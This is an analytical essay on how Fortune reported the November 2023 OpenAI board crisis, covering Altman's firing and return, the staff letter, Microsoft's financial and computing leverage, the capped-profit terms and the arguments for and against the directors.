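# Fortune's Reporting on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

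## The five days and how Fortune reported them

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Late the next Tuesday, the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Fortune, an American business magazine best known for its yearly Fortune 500 ranking of the largest US companies by revenue, followed the affair closely from the first afternoon. Its intended readers are executives and investors, so much of its coverage is about who controlled OpenAI and who stood to lose money.

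OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023) pointed out that OpenAI still declared on its most recent tax return that it worked "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But building AI is expensive, and in 2019 the charity set up a capped-profit company to raise money. Investors in this company could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and they got no vote. The charity's board controlled the whole group and could dismiss its chief executive without consulting investors.

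Directors of an ordinary company owe their legal duty to the company and its shareholders, but OpenAI's directors answered to the nonprofit's mission, which was to benefit "humanity, not OpenAI investors" (OpenAI's website, quoted in Carrier Management, 2023). *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that investors had to accept when they bought in that the founding charter "always comes first", even if they lost their stake.

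The nonprofit board had six members that November, and MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, named them all. Altman was one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, chaired the board. The other four did the firing:

- Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
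- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Brockman was not on the video call in which they dismissed Altman, even though he was the chairman.

### From the firing to the return

*Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023), Fortune's first story on the firing, contained little information beyond OpenAI's blog post, in which the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, immediately became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman but wanted to keep him as president; he quit within hours. Shares in Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, fell 1.7%, erasing nearly $47 billion of market value.

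By Saturday the directors were under pressure to reverse Altman's firing. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) was a running digest of other newsrooms' reporting. Axios had a memo in which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, assured staff that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance" and attributed it to a "breakdown in communication". The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and restore Altman, then wavered and let a 5 p.m. deadline pass.

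On Sunday Altman and Brockman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief, was among the executives pressing the directors to resign. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023), a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried on its site, reported that the talks had stalled over whether the existing directors would leave, as Altman wanted. The directors had accepted this in principle and were vetting successors, but would not formally step down.

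That night the board hired Emmett Shear, who had cofounded the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim CEO, making him OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, reported that Sutskever had told staff that Shear would take over and Altman would not return. Semafor's *Former Twitch Chief Executive Emmett Shear to become interim CEO at OpenAI* (2023) supports this from separate sources, who added that the talks had failed over who should sit on a new board.

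Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by announcing that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. Fortune's articles give different times for the announcement. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) puts it just before midnight on Sunday, and *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) puts it at around 3 a.m. on Monday. Both can be right, since midnight in California is 3 a.m. in New York. MacLellan's "early hours of Sunday morning" is a day too early, and would put Microsoft's offer before the collapse of the talks that prompted it.

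On Monday, most of OpenAI's employees threatened in a letter to follow Altman to Microsoft, and Sutskever publicly changed his mind. Some of OpenAI's venture capital investors were meanwhile looking into suing the board. Shear's plan for his first 30 days included an investigation into what had gone wrong, but he did not stay that long. Late on Tuesday in California, early Wednesday in the east, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman's return. Fortune's site carried the news by 1:51 a.m. Eastern time in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023).

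Shear said he was "deeply pleased". *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement* (Chloe Taylor, 2023) seems to take its figure from Shear's own post about 72 hours of intense work. Judging by the times on Fortune's stories, closer to 50 hours passed between his appointment and the agreement.

The new board had three members. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and former chairman of Twitter, became chair. Larry Summers had been US Treasury Secretary and president of Harvard. D'Angelo was the only old director to stay. Confino (2023), in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks 'ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class'*, reported that Altman had asked for a board seat and, by the Wall Street Journal's account, did not get one. Confino also reported that Summers had been a special adviser since 2011 to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture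 capital firm with money in OpenAI. These details suggest that Altman's victory was not total and that the new board was not a clean break with investors.

Confino wrote on Wednesday that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever might still return as directors. By Friday, Hetzner treated all three as having been replaced by people "considered more investor-friendly". The crisis formally ended on 29 November. Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that Altman had taken office again, Murati had returned to her old job and Microsoft had gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote that Sutskever would not be a director and that the company was discussing how he could keep working there.

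### The staff letter

In an ultimatum dated 20 November, OpenAI staff told the directors that firing Altman and removing Brockman had "undermined our mission and our company", and that they could not work for people who lacked competence and judgement. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reports that staff also accused the board of negotiating in bad faith and of being willing to destroy the company. Staff also complained that, despite many requests, the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

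The staff wanted every current director to resign, and Altman and Brockman to return. They also wanted new independent directors, and Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* names the two they suggested, Bret Taylor and former US congressman Will Hurd. Only Taylor joined the board. If the board refused, the signatories would leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

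Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had fired Altman, also signed, and so demanded his own resignation. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote that morning. Hetzner and Ivanova described him as the man widely believed to have led the move against Altman, so this was a serious loss for the other three. Sutskever later testified, CTech reported, that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". If the other three shared that expectation, the directors fired Altman without realizing that their staff might walk out. Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in the spring of 2024.

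The reported number of signatories varies by report and by the hour it was written. *OpenAI's meltdown* (Confino, 2023), an explainer from Monday afternoon, gives the same low figure as Fortune's morning stories. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) gives the most exact figure.

| Report | Published (Eastern time for Fortune) | Signatures | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
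| Hetzner and Ivanova | 20 November, 10:45 a.m. | more than 500 | 700 |
| Shontell | 20 November, 11:39 a.m. | over 500 | about 700 |
| Confino | 20 November, 3:56 p.m. | over 500 | 700 |
| Mathews | 20 November, 5:39 p.m. | nearly all | more than 700 |
| The Irish Times | 21 November | 747 by the end of Monday | 770 |
| Gordon | 22 November, 1:51 a.m. | 700 | not given |
| Metz | 29 November | nearly all | roughly 770 |

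The reported counts differ mostly because employees kept signing through the day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reproduces a post by the journalist Kara Swisher that put the early count at 505 of 700, and cites Bloomberg for a total above 700 by Monday afternoon. The reports also differ on the size of the workforce. Swisher's 505 signatories are 72% of 700 employees but 66% of 770. This difference hardly mattered by the evening, when 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed.

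Six months later, Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, described the revolt as the work of an organisation "marching in lockstep, aligned around a common mission". That is probably too generous an explanation of why people signed. OpenAI's employees were in the middle of a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy their stakes at a valuation of $86 billion, and Shontell considered the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained firing and the prospect of losing a great deal of money all gave employees reason to sign that Monday, and we can't tell from a list of names how much each mattered.

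Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, also wrote that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. If so, the revolt was partly the investors' project. But Shontell supports the claim only with the phrase "which I understand", and neither Confino's explainer nor the reports by Mathews and by Hetzner and Ivanova, all from the same day, mention it. Shontell was well placed to hear such things, but without other support the claim is only a lead.

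### What the coverage consists of

Fortune's archive has at least fifteen items about OpenAI dated 20 November alone. The fifteen before those run from Friday evening to Sunday night. Fortune credits seven of them to one writer, Steve Mollman, and three to the Associated Press (AP) or Bloomberg, so "Fortune reported" can refer to another news organization's work.

Fortune's firmest reporting came from documents, because anyone else who had them could check it. In *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, Mathews (2023) reports that investment materials she saw from earlier that year contained nothing like a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a named leader leaves. Her report on the threatened lawsuits relies on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the situation. Their accounts are decent evidence that some firms were considering a suit on Monday, but they don't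 show that the firms had a case, and Mathews wrote that it was unclear what they would allege.

A second group of stories repeats other outlets' scoops. Robison's piece on Shear shows the risk. On Sunday, Bloomberg reported that Murati was working to rehire Altman, and within minutes The Information reported that Shear was replacing her. Robison credited both and led with the later report, which was correct, but the photo caption still describes Murati as "planning to rehire" Altman. Someone who read the story half an hour earlier could have drawn the opposite conclusion about who had won.

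Fortune also called people who study boards. Evan Epstein, who teaches law at UC Law San Francisco, was astonished to learn from MacLellan that the board had not told its chairman about the decision beforehand. His surprise is good evidence of how boards normally work, but it has no bearing on whether Altman misled the directors. MacLellan conceded that outsiders had too little information to judge the decision.

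The newsletters mix news with the writer's own views. The 21 November edition of Term Sheet, Fortune's newsletter on venture capital and private equity, recapped Mathews's reporting on the lawsuits and immediately added, "Personally, I don't blame the VCs" (Fortune, 2023). The recap is sourced reporting, while the remark expresses the columnist's sympathy. Readers can't judge an item's reliability by the newsletter format alone, because Mathews's findings from the investment materials also appeared in Term Sheet.

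Fortune also published commentary by outsiders, including a 27 November essay by Ann Skeet under a headline saying that the board had "made the right choice". The essay is better read as an opposing view that Fortune chose to print than as the magazine's verdict, because Fortune's own writers were mostly much harder on the directors.

AP and Bloomberg stories on Fortune's site carry its name at the top of the page but rely on the agencies' reporting. Oreskovic's digest cites Bloomberg for the same Sunday talks covered in the Bloomberg piece by Chang and colleagues, so a reader who finds both on Fortune's site might mistake one set of anonymous sources for two separate confirmations. Those sources were right that Bret Taylor would join the new board. They also suggested, more tentatively, that a Microsoft executive could get a seat, but Microsoft ended up with a non-voting observer.

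On 19 November, Fortune (2023) ran a story on Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who was alarmed that investors might overpower the board. Marcus had been sharing Fortune's analysis of Microsoft's hold over OpenAI from that morning, *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023). His alarm may have come partly from that analysis, so it may not be the independent support it appears to be.

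Fortune also rewrote some stories without changing the original time at the top. *Sam Altman has been reinstated as OpenAI CEO* (Mollman, 2023) is dated 19 November, two days before there was any agreement to reinstate him. A note at the end says Fortune updated the story on 22 November, but other stories have no such note. Robison's first report is timed at 3:40 p.m. on the Friday, yet it includes Brockman's resignation, which came hours after the firing. The Bloomberg story on that resignation, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023), went up at 8:22 p.m. Oreskovic's digest is dated Saturday evening but opens with Sunday's news. These times therefore don't reliably show when Fortune learned of the events it reported.

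## The case that money and computing power decided the outcome

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, published the magazine's main explanation of the crisis on the morning of Sunday 19 November, about 17 hours before Microsoft offered Altman a job. Kahn argued that if Altman got his position back, it would be mostly because of Satya Nadella. Microsoft had no say over who ran OpenAI, but it supplied the cash and the computers, and Kahn expected those to outweigh the board's legal powers.

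### Who owned OpenAI and who controlled it

Kahn describes four layers, which from the top down are:

- the nonprofit, with its six-member board
- a controlling company, through which the nonprofit managed everything below
- a holding company, which the nonprofit, the employees and the venture capital investors owned together but only the controlling company could run
- the capped-profit company, which did the actual business; the holding company owned most of it and Microsoft a minority

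Investors put money into the bottom two layers of OpenAI's structure, but the power to hire and fire stayed at the top. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later examined the contracts to determine whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the controlling company set OpenAI's strategy and ran its daily operations, and Microsoft's voting rights gave it little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor. That fits Kahn's account. Mathews, who had seen a structure map from late 2022, instead lists Microsoft among the owners of the holding company, perhaps because her map predates the January 2023 agreements.

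Kahn also wrote that none of the six directors could have a financial interest in the business, and Mathews repeated this the next day. But when OpenAI set up the capped-profit company, it wrote that a minority of directors could hold stakes at any one time, though they could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission (OpenAI, 2019). On a board of six, that allows two. Unless OpenAI tightened the rule later, Kahn and Mathews were wrong. The American Bazaar reported that Sutskever testified in 2026 about his stake in OpenAI. He left the company in spring 2024, so he probably held some of that stake while he was a director. Kahn's argument still holds, because neither Microsoft nor the venture firms had a board seat, but the board was probably less financially independent than Fortune's readers would have thought.

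Some people blamed Nadella for investing so much without a board seat. Brockman had told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that Microsoft had a right to one but had not used it. The CMA found that Microsoft never did, and that the 2023 agreements no longer included the right. Kahn left the earlier right out of his November article, although he had reported it himself and it arguably helps his case, since a company that gives up a board seat may believe it has enough influence without one.

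### Who would be paid

Profits above the investors' cap went to the nonprofit. Kahn puts the cap at 100 times the original investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. That cap applied only to the first round of investors, such as Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Microsoft invested later, on different terms.

Fortune had obtained documents with those terms ten months before the crisis. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported that once the first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would get 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had its $13 billion back. Its share would then fall to 49% until it had made $92 billion. The other investors and the employees would together get another 49%, until they had made about $150 billion.

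If OpenAI makes $1 billion in profit in one year while Microsoft is still recovering its $13 billion, Microsoft takes $750 million. Once Microsoft has recovered that money, it takes $490 million of the $1 billion, the other investors and the employees take $490 million, and the nonprofit gets $20 million. The nonprofit gets the whole billion only after everyone else has reached their caps. For Microsoft alone to reach $92 billion, OpenAI would need total profits of nearly $180 billion. It would need a little over $17 billion to return the first $13 billion and about $161 billion to pay the other $79 billion.

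Microsoft's cap was therefore about seven times its investment, but it could rise. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a January 2023 Microsoft memo under which the $92 billion cap would grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. The trial was over a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder, who sued OpenAI and Microsoft for abandoning the charity's mission. It began in spring 2026. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that the nonprofit would get only about $6 billion of the first $275 billion, or 2.2%, and that the yearly increases would reduce what it received after that. The cap would have enriched the nonprofit only if OpenAI had made enormous profits quickly. OpenAI abolished the caps in its 2025 restructuring, according to Transformer's *What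 you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

These terms may also explain a figure that confused many readers. Beltran (2023), in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*, repeated a New York Times report that Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI, which sounds like nearly half the votes. Kahn found in the documents that Microsoft had a temporary claim on 49% of the profits and almost no say in how OpenAI was run.

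### Kahn's argument

Kahn began by reporting that OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. He concluded that it might not survive without steady payments from Microsoft.

Kahn's January article lists OpenAI's projected costs as $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for everything else. Kahn reported the total, $544.5 million, as the net loss, but a net loss is costs minus revenue, so the figure should have been nearer $515 million. In November he had also presented the projections as results. Neither problem much affects his argument, because OpenAI was spending about 18 times what it earned, and more than three quarters of the spending was on computing and data.

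OpenAI was earning far more by the autumn of 2023. In *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*, Chloe Taylor (2023) suggested that sales might be getting high enough to cover the previous year's loss. Kahn knew the $80 million figure but replied that costs had probably risen too. Altman had said that training GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, cost more than $100 million, and one rough estimate put the cost of running ChatGPT at $700,000 a day. OpenAI was also reportedly offering researchers seven-figure pay. (Kahn wrote that revenue was ten times OpenAI's January forecast, but his own January article gives a forecast of $200 million for 2023, which makes it about five times.) Later figures support Kahn's guess about costs. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI expected to lose around $5 billion that year and that its largest expense was computing power from Microsoft.

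Kahn argued that only Microsoft could fill the gap. Most of the venture firms had bought their stakes from employees and earlier investors, so their money had never reached OpenAI. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion but, according to a Semafor report Kahn cited, had handed over only a fraction of it, so Nadella could hold back the next instalment.

Computing power gave Nadella even more leverage. OpenAI trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres. It could not easily move to another supplier, because the specialised chips it needed were scarce everywhere and tens of millions of customers depended on the service. If Nadella cut off access, OpenAI could perhaps sue for breach of contract, but Kahn thought Microsoft could do serious damage before the case reached court. In the longer run, Microsoft could also replace OpenAI's models with a competitor's, or with those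 of a new company under Altman.

Kahn traced all this back to Microsoft's first investment in 2019, and called the structure "basically a time bomb" from then on. Altman had largely designed it to raise huge sums while keeping any single technology giant from controlling AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks), but he then got most of the money and computing power from Microsoft. Kahn had expressed a similar view in January, when he wrote that OpenAI was essentially "lending the company to Microsoft".

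### What his colleagues added

Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that OpenAI's investors couldn't vote out the directors, as shareholders normally can, so the board was free to make a decision that might cost the company hundreds of employees. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that investors had little formal say but "a lot to say because they provide the capital". Like Kahn, Confino thought Microsoft's strongest leverage was its ability to withhold computing power.

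Aspan compared OpenAI with ordinary charities, which depend on rich donors and often have to listen to them. That autumn, the financiers Marc Rowan and Leon Cooperman had threatened to stop giving to universities over the universities' responses to events in Israel and Gaza. Aspan predicted that OpenAI's nonprofit would lose for the same reason, about 13 hours before Fortune reported Altman's return.

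Aspan also mentions counterexamples, the clothing company Patagonia and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, where a nonprofit lives off the earnings of a business it owns. OpenAI's business, by contrast, needed billions from outsiders. This comparison supports Kahn's argument, because it suggests that nonprofit control can last when the business supports itself, and that OpenAI's weak point was its need for cash. But Aspan's best argument, taken from the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, is more about people. Levine granted that the board had all the legal rights, but asked what use they would be if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft.

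*Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* (Jones, 2023) gives Fortune's most striking figure for Microsoft's success, a $63 billion gain by midday on Monday, when the shares reached $378. About three quarters of that gain only made up for the nearly $47 billion Microsoft had lost on Friday. The shares then slipped to $377.44 by the close, which took off another $4 billion across 7.429 billion shares. That leaves about $12 billion, less than half a percent of Microsoft's $2.8 trillion value. Shareholders were probably relieved that Altman had not gone to a competitor, as an analyst quoted by Jones had feared, but their relief is poor evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

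### Microsoft's weak position

If Microsoft had controlled OpenAI, it would presumably have known that the board was about to fire the chief executive. Nadella learned of the firing one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report that Confino cites. The CMA puts the gap at less than an hour and found that the board never consulted Microsoft about the decision.

Lazzaro (2023) concluded in *Upended overnight, the red-hot generative AI market is suddenly up for grabs* that Microsoft had been in an "extremely high-risk situation all along". Microsoft had built its own products on the models of a company whose directors had no obligation to it. At the 2026 trial, Nadella similarly described Microsoft as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. By The Information's count, more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic that weekend, and some were also looking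 at other cloud providers.

This is a real problem for Kahn's argument. If Nadella had cut off OpenAI's computers, he would have damaged Microsoft's own products and driven away customers he was trying to reassure. The CMA agrees with Kahn that computing power gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI. But the published version of its decision, which omits some confidential passages, mentions no threat to withhold computing power that November. Microsoft may not have needed to make a threat, since the directors knew that their models ran on its computers.

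A stronger objection is that control of the money and the data centres wasn't enough on its own. Microsoft and the venture firms were pushing for Altman's return by Saturday. Everything Kahn describes was already true that weekend, but the board hired Shear anyway. It gave in two days later, after Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI and nearly all the staff had threatened to accept.

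Hetzner explains this better. He wrote that the threat of losing the staff ended the crisis, and that Nadella forced the board to act by guaranteeing jobs to all of them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, supported this under oath in 2026. Luciano-Adams quotes her as saying that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board because it made the threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage.

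Nadella described his motives as defensive, saying he wanted to stop OpenAI's staff from starting a separate company or scattering to competitors. He had Microsoft's lawyers preparing a new company by 18 November, the day before Kahn's article. Courthouse News reported that he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman away from Google and Musk's xAI. Nadella had good reason to describe his motives this way in a trial where Musk accused Microsoft of engineering a coup. Still, the dates fit his account, and a company in Microsoft's position had plenty to fear.

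Kahn's argument is stronger on this point. Other companies wanted OpenAI's staff, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce publicly offered to match their pay. But Microsoft had the data centres the staff already used and a licence to most of OpenAI's technology, so they could have moved there together and continued much the same work. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told Confino that the board had practically handed OpenAI's intellectual property to Microsoft "on a platter". Money and computing power probably mattered most indirectly, by making it believable that the staff would leave.

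### The share sale

The venture firms had less leverage than Microsoft. Mathews had found that they had no key-person clause. She reported that some firms were considering a lawsuit, and one of her sources believed that several would contribute to the cost. Their case would have been difficult because they had agreed to put OpenAI's charter before their returns.

But the firms had some influence over OpenAI's employees through the tender offer, because employees relied on such sales to turn their stakes into cash. In April 2023, investors had bought $300 million worth at a price that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. The venture firm Thrive Capital was leading the new sale at a valuation of $86 billion, so a stake worth $1 million in April would sell for roughly $3 million.

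The firing immediately put OpenAI's share sale at risk. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall. On Sunday, Kahn wrote that if investors threatened to pull out, many employees would have a reason to leave, "or at least threaten to do so", unless Altman came back. The staff letter appeared the next day. Kahn's prediction was the best in his article, although he treated the employees as a secondary source of pressure.

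The share sale gave employees more reason to threaten to leave than to actually leave. If they had all gone to Microsoft, their stakes in OpenAI might have become worthless. They would get their money only if the board gave in. The board did give in, and Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on track as soon as Altman returned. It went ahead at the same $86 billion valuation, according to Trusted Insight (2024).

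Later sales were larger. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 OpenAI let each eligible current employee sell up to $10 million worth, and CTech puts the valuation in a 2026 sale at $852 billion. Employees could not have counted on that in November 2023, but they knew that a sale was weeks away and that it depended on Altman, which gave them a reason to want him back whatever Microsoft did.

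### Whether Altman's return proves that Microsoft was in control

Kahn wrote that if the directors asked Altman back and resigned, it would prove that OpenAI could not take billions from a technology giant and stay free of its control. The directors did ask him back, and all of them except D'Angelo resigned.

It is hard to dispute that Altman's structure failed. The directors used their power to dismiss him and had to reverse the decision within five days. But the employees could have forced the reversal mainly for their own reasons, so Altman's return doesn't by itself show that Microsoft was in control.

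After reading internal documents from Microsoft and OpenAI, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the November 2023 events. It found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that Altman himself, OpenAI's executives and the staff each played an important part. Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the board after the firing. The CMA distinguishes "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, from "de facto control", the ability to decide it. It decided that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. This decision is weaker evidence about 2023 because it describes the relationship in March 2025, after Microsoft had given up some of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power.

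The 2026 trial then produced evidence that supports Kahn's case. In messages during the negotiations, Nadella objected to putting Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, on the new board. He told the court that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board later. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. That may be true, but it is unusual for a charity's largest commercial partner to help choose the people who will oversee it. The CMA had described Microsoft's part in choosing the board as indirect and "not decisive". The messages fit that description, though they make Microsoft's influence look stronger than the phrase suggests.

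Gary Marcus admired Kahn's article but stated its conclusion more accurately. In *No one person should be trusted here*, he wrote that people with a stake in the business, "both employees and investors", had set out to undo the board's decision. On this account, Microsoft had a large part in the outcome but did not control OpenAI. It also explains why the board could resist Microsoft and the venture firms on Sunday but could no longer do so on Tuesday, when nearly the whole staff had joined them.

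## The case against the board and the case for it

Fortune's writers and the people they interviewed mostly agreed that the directors had handled the firing badly. It was harder to say whether the directors had been wrong to fire Altman, because they would not explain what he had done. MacLellan set out the case against the directors on Monday 20 November, when Altman still seemed to be on his way to Microsoft. After speaking to three academics and an experienced company director, she listed five missteps.

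### Five missteps

The first was the board's structure, which gave investors no say and which MacLellan called "weird to begin with". Her experts disagreed about this. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University's business school thought that the nonprofit structure made sense for OpenAI's strategy, but that the pressure to make money from the technology had perhaps been too great. It is also odd to blame the directors for a structure that, as MacLellan wrote, Altman had set up.

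Her second criticism was that the board was small and inexperienced. Laurie Yoler, a venture capitalist who has sat on more than 25 company boards, told her that companies do better with a larger board and a broad mix of experience. Directors don't need knowledge of AI to deal with big partners, unhappy employees and conflicts of interest, which come up at every company.

Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, of Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, had all left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, according to Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*. Their departures made the firing possible, because four votes would not have been enough on a board of nine. In sworn evidence for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).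 This became feasible only when the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Third, the directors kept their chairman, Brockman, out of the decision, for a reason that MacLellan could not have known. Sutskever had written critical memos about both Brockman and Altman, and he sent the Altman memo only to the three independent directors because he feared that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". A chairman can hardly lead a discussion of complaints about himself, but a more experienced board would probably have had a procedure for this.

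The fourth misstep was announcing the news on a Friday afternoon. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, said this left no time for the conversations that might have reassured employees, and that "it just looks fishy". The timing seems important because the staff then spent a whole weekend without an explanation and wrote their letter at the end of it.

Finally, the board told investors nothing in advance. MacLellan accepted that it had no duty to consult them, but Epstein thought their surprise showed "how little governance this thing has". Warning Microsoft would have been risky, since Nadella might have tried to stop the firing, but the directors would at least have learned how strongly he would object.

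Pozner's last point is the most damaging. She thought the board may have made the right call but defeated its own purpose, because it risked "relinquishing control over the direction of AI". When she spoke, Altman and his staff looked likely to end up at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit board's authority. Instead he returned to OpenAI, and three of the directors lost their seats. They would have lost their power to restrain him in either case, so her criticism holds even if everything they believed about him was true.

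### Skeet's defence of the board

A week later Fortune published *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (Skeet, 2023), by an outside contributor who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Skeet argued that the directors of a nonprofit have a special duty to make sure it fulfils its mission, and that they have cause to act if they think the chief executive is not doing that. She also argued that OpenAI's mission could justify moving slowly even if investors disliked it.

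Skeet also faulted Altman. He was reportedly trying to start two other companies, and by his own admission he had not stayed close enough to his board.

The headline makes a stronger claim than the essay. Skeet wrote that "we still don't know" how Altman had failed to be straightforward, so she could show that the directors had the right to fire him but not that they had good grounds. She also thought they had a duty to look after OpenAI's assets, and the company could do little research if most of its staff quit.

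Skeet was harder on Toner, who in October 2023 had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Toner defended the paper as academic freedom, but Skeet considered it a conflict of interest and thought Toner should have resigned before writing it. Sutskever later called the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" and testified that he had at one point supported removing Toner from the board. He still voted with her a few weeks after the paper came out.

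### Toner's complaints and the replies

Toner first gave her side to the Wall Street Journal in December 2023. *One of the two female OpenAI board members* (Robison, 2023), Fortune's summary of the interview, reported that she would not discuss specifics but said the cause of Altman's firing was a lack of trust, not AI safety. She said the directors had wanted to make OpenAI stronger, not to slow its work.

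Toner also described an "intimidation tactic" in which one of OpenAI's lawyers told her that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duty (her legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit) unless she resigned immediately. She replied that even OpenAI's destruction might fit its mission. This is reasonable as a general point about a charity, because its directors serve its purpose and need not always preserve its business. But it is a weak defence of taking that risk in November 2023 if the firing had nothing to do with safety. Sutskever, who had heard Toner make the same point to OpenAI's executives, testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

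She gave details in May 2024 on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. Fortune covered the interview in two articles on 29 May, Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, and Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*. Between them they list four specific complaints:

- OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without warning the board, and the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".
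- Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI.
- On several occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked.
- After Toner's paper came out, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

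Toner said Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, so it took years for the four directors to conclude that they could not believe him. She also said two executives had reported "psychological abuse" and sent the board screenshots, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*.

OpenAI did not answer Hetzner's request for comment. It told Meyer it was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and cited an outside review that had found the firing was not about safety. Altman said he did not benefit from the Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and he had given up control of it by the time of the podcast. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the new directors,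 defended him as "highly forthcoming".

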